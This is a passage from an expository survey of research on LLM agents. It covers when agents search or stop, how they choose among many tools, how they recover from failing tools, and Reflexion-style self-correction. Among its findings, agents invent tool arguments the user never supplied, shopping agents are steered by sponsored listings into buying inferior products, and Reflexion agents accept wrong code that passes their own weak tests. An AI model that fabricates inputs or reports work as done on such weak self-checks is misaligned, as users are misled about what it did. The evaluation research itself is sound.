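At any step, an agent that controls its own searches can over-search, by looking up something it already knows or has already found, or under-search, by relying on memory or guesswork when a search would have given the right answer. Over a whole run, it can also stop too early or too late. Telling it to search more, or less, tends to reduce one error and increase its opposite.

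### School arithmetic with the numbers hidden

In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how having to gather its own information affects an agent's performance. They started with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that language models solve easily. A problem might say that a bookshelf has 20 books at the top and 40 at the bottom, and ask how many it has in total. The researchers had a language model turn each fact in a problem into a separate document, such as a receipt or an inventory. They put all the documents in one searchable store and gave the agent only the question. They also added names and dates so that each question referred to only one set of facts, and removed the name from the text of 30% of the documents so that a search for the name would not find everything.

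The store held 32,315 documents for 7,323 problems, and a typical problem needed four of them. A search returned the five closest documents, and the agent could ask for more, five at a time. The harness allowed up to 50 tool calls.

This design presents each problem in two forms to isolate how much performance drops when a model has to search for information. In one form, the prompt contains all the right documents, so the model only has to read and do arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved in that form. Most of the drop in the search form must therefore come from working out which facts are missing, finding them with an imperfect search tool, or deciding when to stop. GPT-5 lost about 33 percentage points when it had to search, and DeepSeek-V3 lost about 80.

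| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per task | Runs that found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

All these models now have successors, so the scores are out of date. In general, the models that searched more found more of the documents and answered more questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about three search calls per task and had all the facts in only a quarter of its runs. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one call, so in some runs it did not search at all. GPT-5 answered correctly without finding every document in at least 14% of runs. It may not have needed some of the missing facts, and it may have guessed some of the answers.

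Making agents search for longer does not always improve their accuracy much. When Zhu and colleagues told three open models (Kimi K2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout) to continue whenever they tried to stop, the models' accuracy rose only slightly, while GPT-5's rose steeply with the number of calls it made. The open models made poor use of the extra searches, so stopping too early was not their main problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed GPT-5 mostly because it searched less, but they did not test this by making Gemini continue.

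To see how agents used their calls, they also sorted the documents into 250 groups by topic and recorded which group each search was closest to. Models that more often returned to a topic after leaving it were more accurate. This correlation is partly automatic, because a run needs at least three calls to leave a topic and come back, and several models averaged fewer than three. As a better test, they gave four models a "revisit" tool, which worked exactly like the search tool but came with instructions to use it for returning to earlier queries. This tool and similar ones for thinking and exploring raised accuracy in most cases, but for two of the four models, telling the model to think more worked about as well.

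### Agents trained to search

Every GSM-Agent problem requires a search, so the benchmark is of little use for studying agents that look up things they already know. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines both unnecessary searches and failures to search in R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two agents that other researchers had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Wu and colleagues divided each run into steps. They counted a step with a search as an over-search if the model could have reached the step's answer from its own knowledge and the earlier steps, and a step without a search as an under-search if its answer was wrong.

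To detect over-search, the researchers had the model answer from its own knowledge at the point just before each search, then checked whether that answer matched its answer after searching. To detect under-search, they took the steps where the model didn't search and compared its answers to those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. The tests covered four sets of questions that each require several facts to answer.

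| | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that were unnecessary | 20.2% | 27.7% |
| Steps without a search that gave a wrong answer | 63.0% | 34.0% |

The second row probably overstates how often a search would have helped, because a model can also get a step wrong by misreading a passage it has already found, and another search might not fix that. The first row has a smaller flaw, since the test counts a search as unnecessary whenever the two answers match, even if both are wrong.

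The number of searches supports the same conclusion. MuSiQue, one of the four sets, records how many facts each question needs. Search-R1 made more searches than that on 51% of questions and fewer on 9%, while R1-Searcher made more on 11% and fewer on 22%. Both agents started from the same model, so their different errors evidently come from their training.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose changing the reward. Search-R1's training rewarded any run that ended in a correct answer. Their method, β-GRPO, also requires the model to have been confident in its searches. The lowest probability that the model assigned to any word or word fragment in a search query had to exceed a threshold, β, of 0.4. They applied the method to a 3-billion-parameter model that could already search, because the new reward failed to teach searching from scratch.

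The improved model averaged 34.4% accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 30.9% for a model given the same amount of further training with the ordinary reward. It still gave a wrong answer in 34.7% of the steps where it didn't search (under-search), compared with 42.0% for the other model. Over-search was only slightly lower, at 19.9% instead of 21.1%.

### What newer models choose to look up

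Commercial models differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models and let each decide whether to search the web. Whenever a model searched, they repeated the prompt with search turned off. A language model graded how factual the answers were on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts it searched for | Factuality with search | Same prompts without search |
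|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, and searching made its answers slightly less factual. The other three models gained between 0.5 and 0.7 points. However, the models' results cover different prompts, and those for a model that searches for almost everything will include many prompts where a search cannot help. The grades are also rough, coming within one point of human grades only 67 to 77% of the time.

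All four models got higher grades on the prompts they answered without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they can rely on memory. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers did not test whether searching would have improved the answers.

Instructions in the harness had some effect on these choices. When OpenAI's o4-mini received the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts, down from 634. That was still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140, so most of the difference came from the models themselves.

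Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used questions for which it was clear whether a model should search. Half were about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training had ended, as far as the researchers knew, and half were general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 1% of the general knowledge questions and at least 90% of the news questions. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. When it didn't, it usually chose the option "not enough information", so it often seemed to recognise that it lacked the answer but still didn't search.

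GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, the two selective models, relied partly on a question's wording to decide whether to search. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1, giving credit when it searched and then answered correctly and penalizing most cases in which it didn't search. On news questions without such a clue, the two models' scores fell from about 0.84 to about 0.58. A user who asks about a recent event without saying that it is recent may therefore get an answer from memory.

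### A fixed pipeline against an agent

A designer can also keep these choices from the model and improve the fixed pipeline instead. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, ACL industry track, 2026) compared an "enhanced" pipeline of this kind with an agent. The pipeline had four parts in a fixed order. A router compared each query with examples to decide whether it needed a search. A rewriter then replaced the query with a short invented answer, which tends to resemble the documents more closely than a question does. After the search, a small separate model called a reranker sorted the 20 closest passages by relevance. The agent had only a search tool, and it decided whether to search, how to word the query, and whether to search again.

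The table shows scores out of 100. For the decision to search, the score (F1) combines the share of necessary searches the system made with the share of its searches that were necessary. For the other two tasks, the score (NDCG@10) measures how high the relevant documents ranked in the results.

| Task | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search: finance questions | 95.7 | 98.8 |
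| Deciding whether to search: questions about English grammar | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding whether to search: factual claims to verify | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Wording the query (average of four sets) | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Selecting the best documents (average of two sets) | 49.5 | 43.9 |

The agent's poor result on factual claims is an example of under-search. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute it to needless searching, but their figures contradict this. The agent searched for only 49.3% of the 500 claims that needed it. Given its score of 64.6, it searched for only about 17 of the 500 queries that didn't need a search. Finance and grammar are clearly defined subjects, so the agent could easily tell which questions belonged to them. The claims came from FEVER, which covers all of Wikipedia, and the agent may have treated many of them as things it already knew.

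The agent's advantage in wording came mostly from a set of general questions, where it scored 51.7 against the pipeline's 43.9. The two were about equal on finance questions. The pipeline did better at selecting documents because it had a reranker, whereas the agent could only search again. The agent did so 10% of the time, and when it did, on average 53% of the documents were the same as before. Like ReAct after a useless search, the agent rarely found a good new direction after its first attempt.

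On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend combining the two, for instance by adding a reranker to the agent's search tool. Their evidence supports this because reranking improves the results without taking any useful choice away from the model. But the scores in the table measure only the decision to search and the documents found, so they don't show which system gave better answers.

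### Searching for too long

Extra searches can also make an agent less likely to say that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. Access to search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. With o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while the cost and the number of unjustified answers kept rising.

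Harder questions take more searches, but the pattern is similar. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 830 difficult questions, with a store of about 100,000 documents to search. Human annotators had marked the documents that contained useful evidence, so the researchers could see what each search contributed. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question. gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 38.0%, with a median of 33.

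In GSM-Agent, by contrast, the models that searched most were the most accurate. The results are compatible because many of the GSM-Agent models stopped after one to three calls, although a typical problem needed four documents. All the agents that Liu, Mao and colleagues studied searched for much longer, and between 77% and 94% of their searches found no new evidence. Accuracy depended on whether an agent found the key documents at all. On questions where only some agents found one, those agents were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

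Incorrect runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones. In about half to two thirds of the incorrect runs, the agent never found a document that contained the answer, so it had good reason to continue. Better queries would have helped more than stopping earlier. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86 to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming that the agent would have given the same answer if the harness had stopped it early.

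An agent can also keep searching because its tool has failed. One useless result is weak evidence of this. Suppose that half of all search tools are broken and always return useless results, and that a working one does so 40% of the time. After one useless result, the chance that the tool is broken is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 71%.

After five in a row, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵) ≈ 99%. An agent should therefore become more likely to give up as useless results accumulate.

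Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found that most agents keep searching even when they judge the results useless. They gave agents questions from HotpotQA and up to eight actions, and in some runs replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. When asked, the models called these results useless 97 to 100% of the time. After five such results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped and answered on only one of 284 questions. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, so it often kept searching when it could already have answered correctly.

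Knowing how many actions they had left didn't solve the problem for small models, which waited until the last one to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit to 16, these models roughly doubled their searches on a failed tool without getting more answers right. When a written rule told models to stop after five useless results, they followed it only partly, if at all. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode produced the opposite error, stopping too early. The model answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool had failed for good, but when the tool recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

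The remedy that worked was to have the harness apply the rule. After five results in a row that the model judged useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. Across six conditions, including some in which the tool recovered, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model that already based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, rose from 63.2% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance. The limit of five suited these tests because the tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. A real tool might need a different limit. The forced answers also come from the model's memory, and a user who wants sources might prefer the agent to report that the search failed.

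A harness can also check whether the agent already has enough evidence. *HALT* (2026) describes a stopping rule that lists the claims an answer depends on and ends the search once the documents support them. The rule reduced redundant searches with little loss of accuracy. But the tests used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the effect was already small at 7 billion.

### Settling for the first good option

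Agents tend to stop searching too early when a task has many acceptable results but one best result. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated online shops where an agent had to buy the product that best met a user's request. The hardest version had 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, bought the best product in 90% of runs when the shop was neutral. When the researchers added common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and a ranking that favoured other products, the agent bought the best product in none of 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements.

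An agent can reasonably stop after a few good options when the first page is a fair sample of the shop, but this fails when the seller controls what comes first. In a separate test in a smaller shop, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

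Research agents have a similar problem. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent looking for improvements over a baseline method tended to accept the first idea that seemed defensible and write its report. Prompting it to draw on ideas from other fields changed where it started, but it still stopped after one shallow pass. The researchers then added an external loop that could prevent the agent from finishing. In one run, the loop kept the agent from stopping because the new method's score was too close to the baseline's to count as an improvement. In another, the agent searched further and still kept the baseline, so the loop did not force it to claim success.

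Li and colleagues built a harness that makes the shopping agents write down the user's goal before browsing and verify their choice before buying. With this harness, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 80% of runs in the hardest shop, up from none. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with the same harness, even though its tasks involved far fewer products. Training it on runs that followed the procedure raised its rate to 22.9%.

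## Large tool sets: finding and choosing the right tool

The agents in the previous section mostly had one search tool and had to decide when to use it. An agent for office work or data analysis may have dozens of tools, and some agents choose from thousands. Each tool can let an agent do more, but it also gives the agent another way to choose wrongly.

For each tool, a harness gives the model a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments, their types and which ones are required. For example, *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) includes a tool called `function_987` that takes a manager's first name and returns the ID numbers and salaries of that manager's staff. To answer a question about the people who report to Shelley, the model calls `function_987` with the argument "Shelley".

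Besides picking a tool and writing its arguments, the model has to decide whether it needs a tool at all. If the task takes several calls, the model must also order them so that each has the inputs it needs, and respond when one fails.

Having an unnecessary tool available can make a model less likely to answer a question. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer without a tool. Adding one related but unnecessary tool cut the share they answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A one-sentence instruction about scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points but also made models use the tool less when they needed it.

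Agents choose the wrong tool when an unsuitable one looks plausible. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes several such cases. An agent that should change a calendar event may create a new one instead, or try to update the event before looking up its ID. It may also confuse two tools with nearly identical names, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`.

### How many tools to show

The number of possible mistakes grows quickly with the number of tools. For a task that takes two calls, an agent with three tools can choose from 3 × 3 = 9 sequences, and an agent with 81 tools can choose from 81 × 81 = 6,561. Nearly all the additional sequences are useless for any one task. Tool definitions also take up context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case in which the definitions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens.

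Many harnesses therefore rank the tools for each request and show the model only the top few. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested lists of different lengths on 120 requests. A text-matching program ranked 370 tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one from the list it received.

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Model picked it when it was there | Right choice overall |
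|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, adjusted to the request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Showing five tools instead of one put the right tool on the list for another 19.2% of requests. But the model chose the wrong tool from the list on 10.9% of all requests, so overall success rose by only 8.3 percentage points. The five-tool list still did best, although it beat the adjusted list by only two requests. When the right tool ranked second to fifth, as it did for 23 requests, the model picked it from the five-tool list only 60.9% of the time.

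### When the right tool stops working

*Hell or High Water* examines a harder situation, in which the agent picks a suitable tool and the tool fails. Wang and colleagues started with Spider, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with the queries that answer them. They kept questions whose query contains a smaller query, because an agent can answer these either by using one function that runs the whole query or by running the two parts separately. The benchmark has 830 questions and 4,450 functions. The functions have meaningless names, so the model has to read their descriptions and cannot infer what they do from code it saw in training.

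When the agent tries a function that could lead to the right answer, the harness replaces it with a version that always fails. The agent gets an error message with the words "currently unavailable" and a suggestion to try a different function. The other route to the answer still works.

In one successful run, an agent built on Qwen 2.5 called `function_987` to look up Shelley's staff and received this error. It then found `function_986`, which lists a manager's staff but needs the manager's ID number. Its first search for a way to get the number failed, but after adding "first name" to the query, it found `function_985`, which returned Shelley's number, 205. With that number, `function_986` returned one employee with a salary of 8,300. To recover, the agent had to abandon the failed tool, split the question in two and find a tool for the part it could not yet do.

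Most agents had trouble recovering. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when it had to search for its tools.

| Model | All tools work | A tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 |

Wang and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four types. In a search failure, the right tool never appears in the search results. In an identification failure, it appears but the agent never uses it. In a chaining failure, the agent finds only one of the two tools it needs or uses them in the wrong order. In a tool-use failure, the agent tries the right tool but gives up before using it correctly. For Gemini, 57.1% of failures were search failures and 25.5% were identification failures. Combining tools was a smaller problem. Gemini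 did slightly better when the remaining route took several calls (43.2%) than when it took one (38.3%).

To separate choosing a tool from searching for one, Wang and colleagues also put the functions directly in the prompt. The smallest set contained only the three functions relevant to the question, and larger sets added irrelevant ones. The paper reports how many of Gemini's runs failed at each size. The success rates below are calculated from those counts, assuming Gemini attempted all 830 questions, and the last three columns show each type of failure as a share of the same total.

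| Tools in prompt | Success | Identification, share of failures | Identification, share of all questions | Chaining, share of all questions | Tool use, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.6% | 32.7% | 8.3% | 4.1% | 13.0% |
| 9 | 60.0% | 45.8% | 18.3% | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| 27 | 45.7% | 54.8% | 29.8% | 9.2% | 15.4% |
| 81 | 38.6% | 54.9% | 33.7% | 9.5% | 18.2% |

As the set grew from 3 to 81 tools, the success rate fell by almost half. Failures to identify the right tool rose from about 8% to 34% of all questions and accounted for about 70% of the additional failures. Between 27 and 81 tools, the success rate fell by another seven percentage points, but identification failures remained about the same share of all failures because tool-use failures also increased. The tools' meaningless names probably made the right one harder to recognise than it would be in a typical product.

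When Wang and colleagues gave agents only irrelevant functions, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying to complete the impossible task.

### Failures without an error message

These models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble with failing tools. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. A tool can fail once or permanently, and it can return either an error message or a result that has the right format but is wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. In some tests, the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail and explained how to recover. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

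| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | – | 71.3 | – |
| Error message, once | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Wrong result, once | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Wrong result, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

With the warning, Claude completed almost as many tasks after a temporary error message as when nothing failed. It could evidently recover from these errors but often didn't without the warning. Permanent failures are harder because the agent has to find another route or, as *Bench2Robust* (2026) also emphasises, recognise that none remains. Wrong results caused by far the most damage, since an agent that trusts a false result has no reason to look for another tool.

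Larger models alone may not solve this problem. Across six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on tasks without failures, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. Changes to the harness can help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes a method that adds a note to a suspicious result, naming the problem and the tools available for recovery. Across four models, this raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1%.

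### Too few tools

Removing too many tools may leave an agent unable to check its work or recover from errors. In *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, Wang and Woisetschläger (2026) tested small models on diagnosing faults and unexpected costs in computer systems. They argue that a model with too few possible actions cannot resolve ambiguity, while too many actions let errors build on one another. In one of their examples, an agent investigated a jump in a company's cloud bill. Its first analysis pointed to two services, S3 and Lambda. The agent repeated the analysis for a narrower period and confirmed that S3 was responsible. Without the second analysis, it would have had to guess between the two services.

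Wang and Woisetschläger used the same tools throughout, so they did not measure the effect of having too few. ToolMaze provides some evidence of that effect. When tools failed, agents did better on tasks that offered a direct substitute for the failed tool than on tasks that could be completed in only one way. They did worse again when the alternatives involved more complicated combinations of tools, although those tasks were also longer. If the harness in the Shelley example had offered only `function_987`, the agent would have had an easy first choice but no way to recover.

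### Fixing the order but not the tools

Another approach keeps all the tools but decides the order of steps in advance. *FlowScout* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates this order automatically from past tasks in one field, their correct answers and the tool calls that solved them. A program finds the most common pattern in these calls, including steps that repeat or happen in parallel. FlowScout turns this pattern into a flowchart with places for tool calls, then adds a step at the start where a model interprets the request and one at the end where a model writes the answer.

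FlowScout then improves the flowchart by running it on past tasks. A language model compares the results with the correct calls and answers, and proposes changes such as a new branch or a rewritten prompt. The system tries up to 30 versions, favouring promising ones while still exploring others, and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of tasks.

The finished flowchart is a workflow, but the model still chooses a tool and its arguments at each tool step. In one case, a user wanted the distance from Birmingham to Sacramento and some hotels in Sacramento. The workflow called two distance tools. A checking step then found that the hotels were missing and activated an optional hotel-search branch, which FlowScout had created before it received the request.

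Hao and colleagues compared FlowScout with ReAct on requests in finance, sports, travel and weather, with 48 to 341 tools per field. Both used the small model GPT-4o-mini to carry out the tasks.

| Average over four fields | ReAct | FlowScout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls, out of 100 | 39.0 | 75.2 |
| Answer quality, out of 100 | 62.7 | 73.8 |
| Seconds per request | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The score for tool calls is

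matching calls / max(calls in the reference solution, calls the system made)

where calls match only if they have the same tool and arguments and come in the same order. A run that makes five calls, including all three in the reference solution, scores 3/5. The score also penalises valid alternatives, which favours FlowScout because it learned from similar reference solutions. On weather requests, ReAct scored only 19.4 for its calls but 63.8 for its answers, slightly above its average. The answer scores, which come from a language model, are therefore a better guide to how much FlowScout helped.

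To measure variation between runs, Hao and colleagues repeated 50 requests from each field ten times and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the answer scores. On average, FlowScout's was 62.1% lower than ReAct's and 27.9% lower than that of AFlow, a system that generates fixed workflows in which language models stand in for the real tools. These figures imply that AFlow varied about half as much as ReAct, so much of the stability probably comes from using a fixed workflow. However, AFlow's answers averaged 61.7, no better than ReAct's.

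A poor fixed order can also be much worse than letting the model choose the order. On finance requests, FlowScout's initial flowchart scored 21.2 for answer quality, compared with 61.1 for ReAct and 73.5 for the improved flowchart. Finding the improved version took about 15 hours. When the researchers replaced the finance tools with similar, unseen ones, FlowScout's lead over ReAct shrank from 12.4 points to 7.0. The tasks needed at most six tool calls, so a fixed order may help less on longer tasks. FlowScout also adds checking steps that ReAct lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. An experiment on translating COBOL programs isolates that effect by keeping the tools identical.

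### Agents that cannot invent an argument

An agent with a fixed order of steps can still call the right tool with a made-up argument. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) prevents this by using models that choose from a list of options instead of writing text. The agent's model first chooses the tool that fits the request, or "none of these". Ordinary code then turns the tool's schema into multiple-choice questions about the arguments. The options come from the request and the schema, and include values that code can derive by fixed rules, such as unit conversions. If the request lacks a required value, the agent asks the user for it.

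Tzanis and Klontzas compared six of these agents with nine language models, each with reasoning on and off. All of them ran on a local computer, as a hospital might require for patient data, and could choose from 157 biomedical tools.

| | System 1 agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled fully correctly | 81.4–93.9% | 61.4–91.3% |
| Calls with an invented value or other invented content | 0% | 5.5–19.7% |
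| Requests with a missing value that the agent invented | 0% | 0–62.1% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the agents can only pick from options the code supplies. They can still pick a wrong option. On 174 requests that lacked a required value, each System 1 agent two to six times filled the gap with a value that belonged elsewhere in the request. Most of the values the language models invented were settings or file paths the user had not mentioned, and some of these may have been harmless.

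Tzanis and Klontzas also report that System 1 agents correctly handled 86.2 to 93.7% of the requests with missing values, while no language model exceeded 5.7%. This comparison is unfair to the language models because a correct response had to call the right tool and leave the missing argument empty, so a model that asked the user for the value failed. A more informative measure is how often a model invented the missing value, which the language model with the best overall accuracy did in 27.6% of these requests.

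The tradeoff for this reliability is that System 1 agents cannot supply an argument from their own knowledge or write one in new words. The test did not measure the full effect of this limit, because it left out argument values that required outside knowledge. Even so, on requests to a database of clinical trials, System 1 agents filled in 82.9% of the stated values correctly on average, compared with 95.4% for language models with reasoning on. The researchers scored only the first call and ran no tools, so they did not test recovery from errors. In the Shelley example, the agent recovered by searching for "employee manager id first name", although the words "manager" and "first name" did not appear in the user's question.

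## Reflexion: the model judges its own failures and tries again

An agent that makes a mistake partway through a task usually has to continue from wherever the mistake left it. Reflexion lets the agent start the task again with a written explanation of what went wrong. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model, which take turns:

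1. The actor attempts the task. It can be a ReAct agent or a model that reasons and answers without tools.
2. The evaluator scores the run, usually as a simple pass or fail.
3. If the run failed, the self-reflection model reads the run, the score and any earlier notes. It then writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The harness adds the note to a memory that holds the latest one to three notes, and resets the task. The actor starts again with the notes in its prompt.

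The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The model doesn't change between attempts, so the agent can learn from earlier ones only through the notes.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2, wrongly wrote that it had found a lamp there, and tried unsuccessfully to turn it on. In its note about the failure, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and turned on the lamp. The search order hadn't caused the failure, but the note also recorded the lamp's location, which was enough for the agent to succeed.

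The model always writes the diagnosis, but it doesn't always decide whether an attempt has failed.

| Task | What decides that an attempt has failed | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A hand-written rule (another version used a language model) | 3 |
| HotpotQA | A comparison with the true answer | 3 |
| Programming | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 1 |

The ALFWorld rule ends an attempt if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. In ALFWorld and HotpotQA, the model therefore explains failures that something else detected. Programming is the only task where the model's own judgement determines when to stop.

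### The results of 2023

With GPT-3 and the hand-written rule, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries. ReAct agents that had the same retries but no notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Both figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they are not comparable with the single-attempt scores of other ALFWorld agents.

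On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised the accuracy of a GPT-4 ReAct agent from 39% to 51%. The harness retried only wrong answers, so a retry could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A real user could not run the agent this way because they don't have the true answers. Shinn and colleagues also report that repeated attempts without notes fixed no questions, which would mean that the whole gain came from the notes, but a later experiment, described below, found otherwise.

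In programming, the agent had no access to the true tests until it submitted its solution. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Problems | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest, Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| 40 hard LeetCode problems, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4's first attempts were equally accurate on the two Python sets, but Reflexion improved accuracy on HumanEval and reduced it on MBPP. The quality of the model's own tests probably explains much of the difference. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the solutions that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. The agent stops as soon as its tests pass, so it didn't try to fix these wrong solutions. About 83.7% of the MBPP solutions it accepted were right, hardly better than GPT-4's first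 attempts.

The tests also led the agent to try to repair working code more often than broken code, because 59% of the MBPP solutions that failed them were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider failing correct code the less serious error, because the agent can identify the wrong test and keep its solution. The fall below GPT-4's starting score suggests that it didn't always do so.

To find out whether the tests or the reflections produced the gains, they removed each in turn on the 50 Rust problems.

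| Model writes and runs tests | Model writes a reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, so it kept editing and broke some programs that had worked. With tests but no reflection, it found errors but didn't fix them. Shinn and colleagues conclude that trial and error without a written diagnosis is ineffective on hard problems. But each step in the table is a difference of only four problems out of 50, which could easily be chance.

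Reflexion made no clear difference on WebShop, the simulated shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at each of 100 requests because the agent was not improving and its notes were unhelpful. They suggest that the shop requires more varied searches than the agent could produce.

### False diagnoses that stay in memory

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong thought within a run, because the agent reads it again at the start of the next attempt. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for such notes in the published logs of Reflexion agents that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 50 of the 134 ALFWorld games, the agent failed at least once and wrote a note. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the notes after the first were near copies of earlier ones. The agent wrote 121 notes in these 16 games, and none named the object the task was about.

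In one game, for example, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct task was in the prompt at the start of every attempt, but the agent kept following its notes.

To test whether these notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 games with the memory erased before each attempt. The agent solved two, both on the first attempt, and did not solve the other 14 within the limit of ten attempts. False notes may have been the main obstacle in those two games, but in most of the others the agent lacked an ability that the task required.

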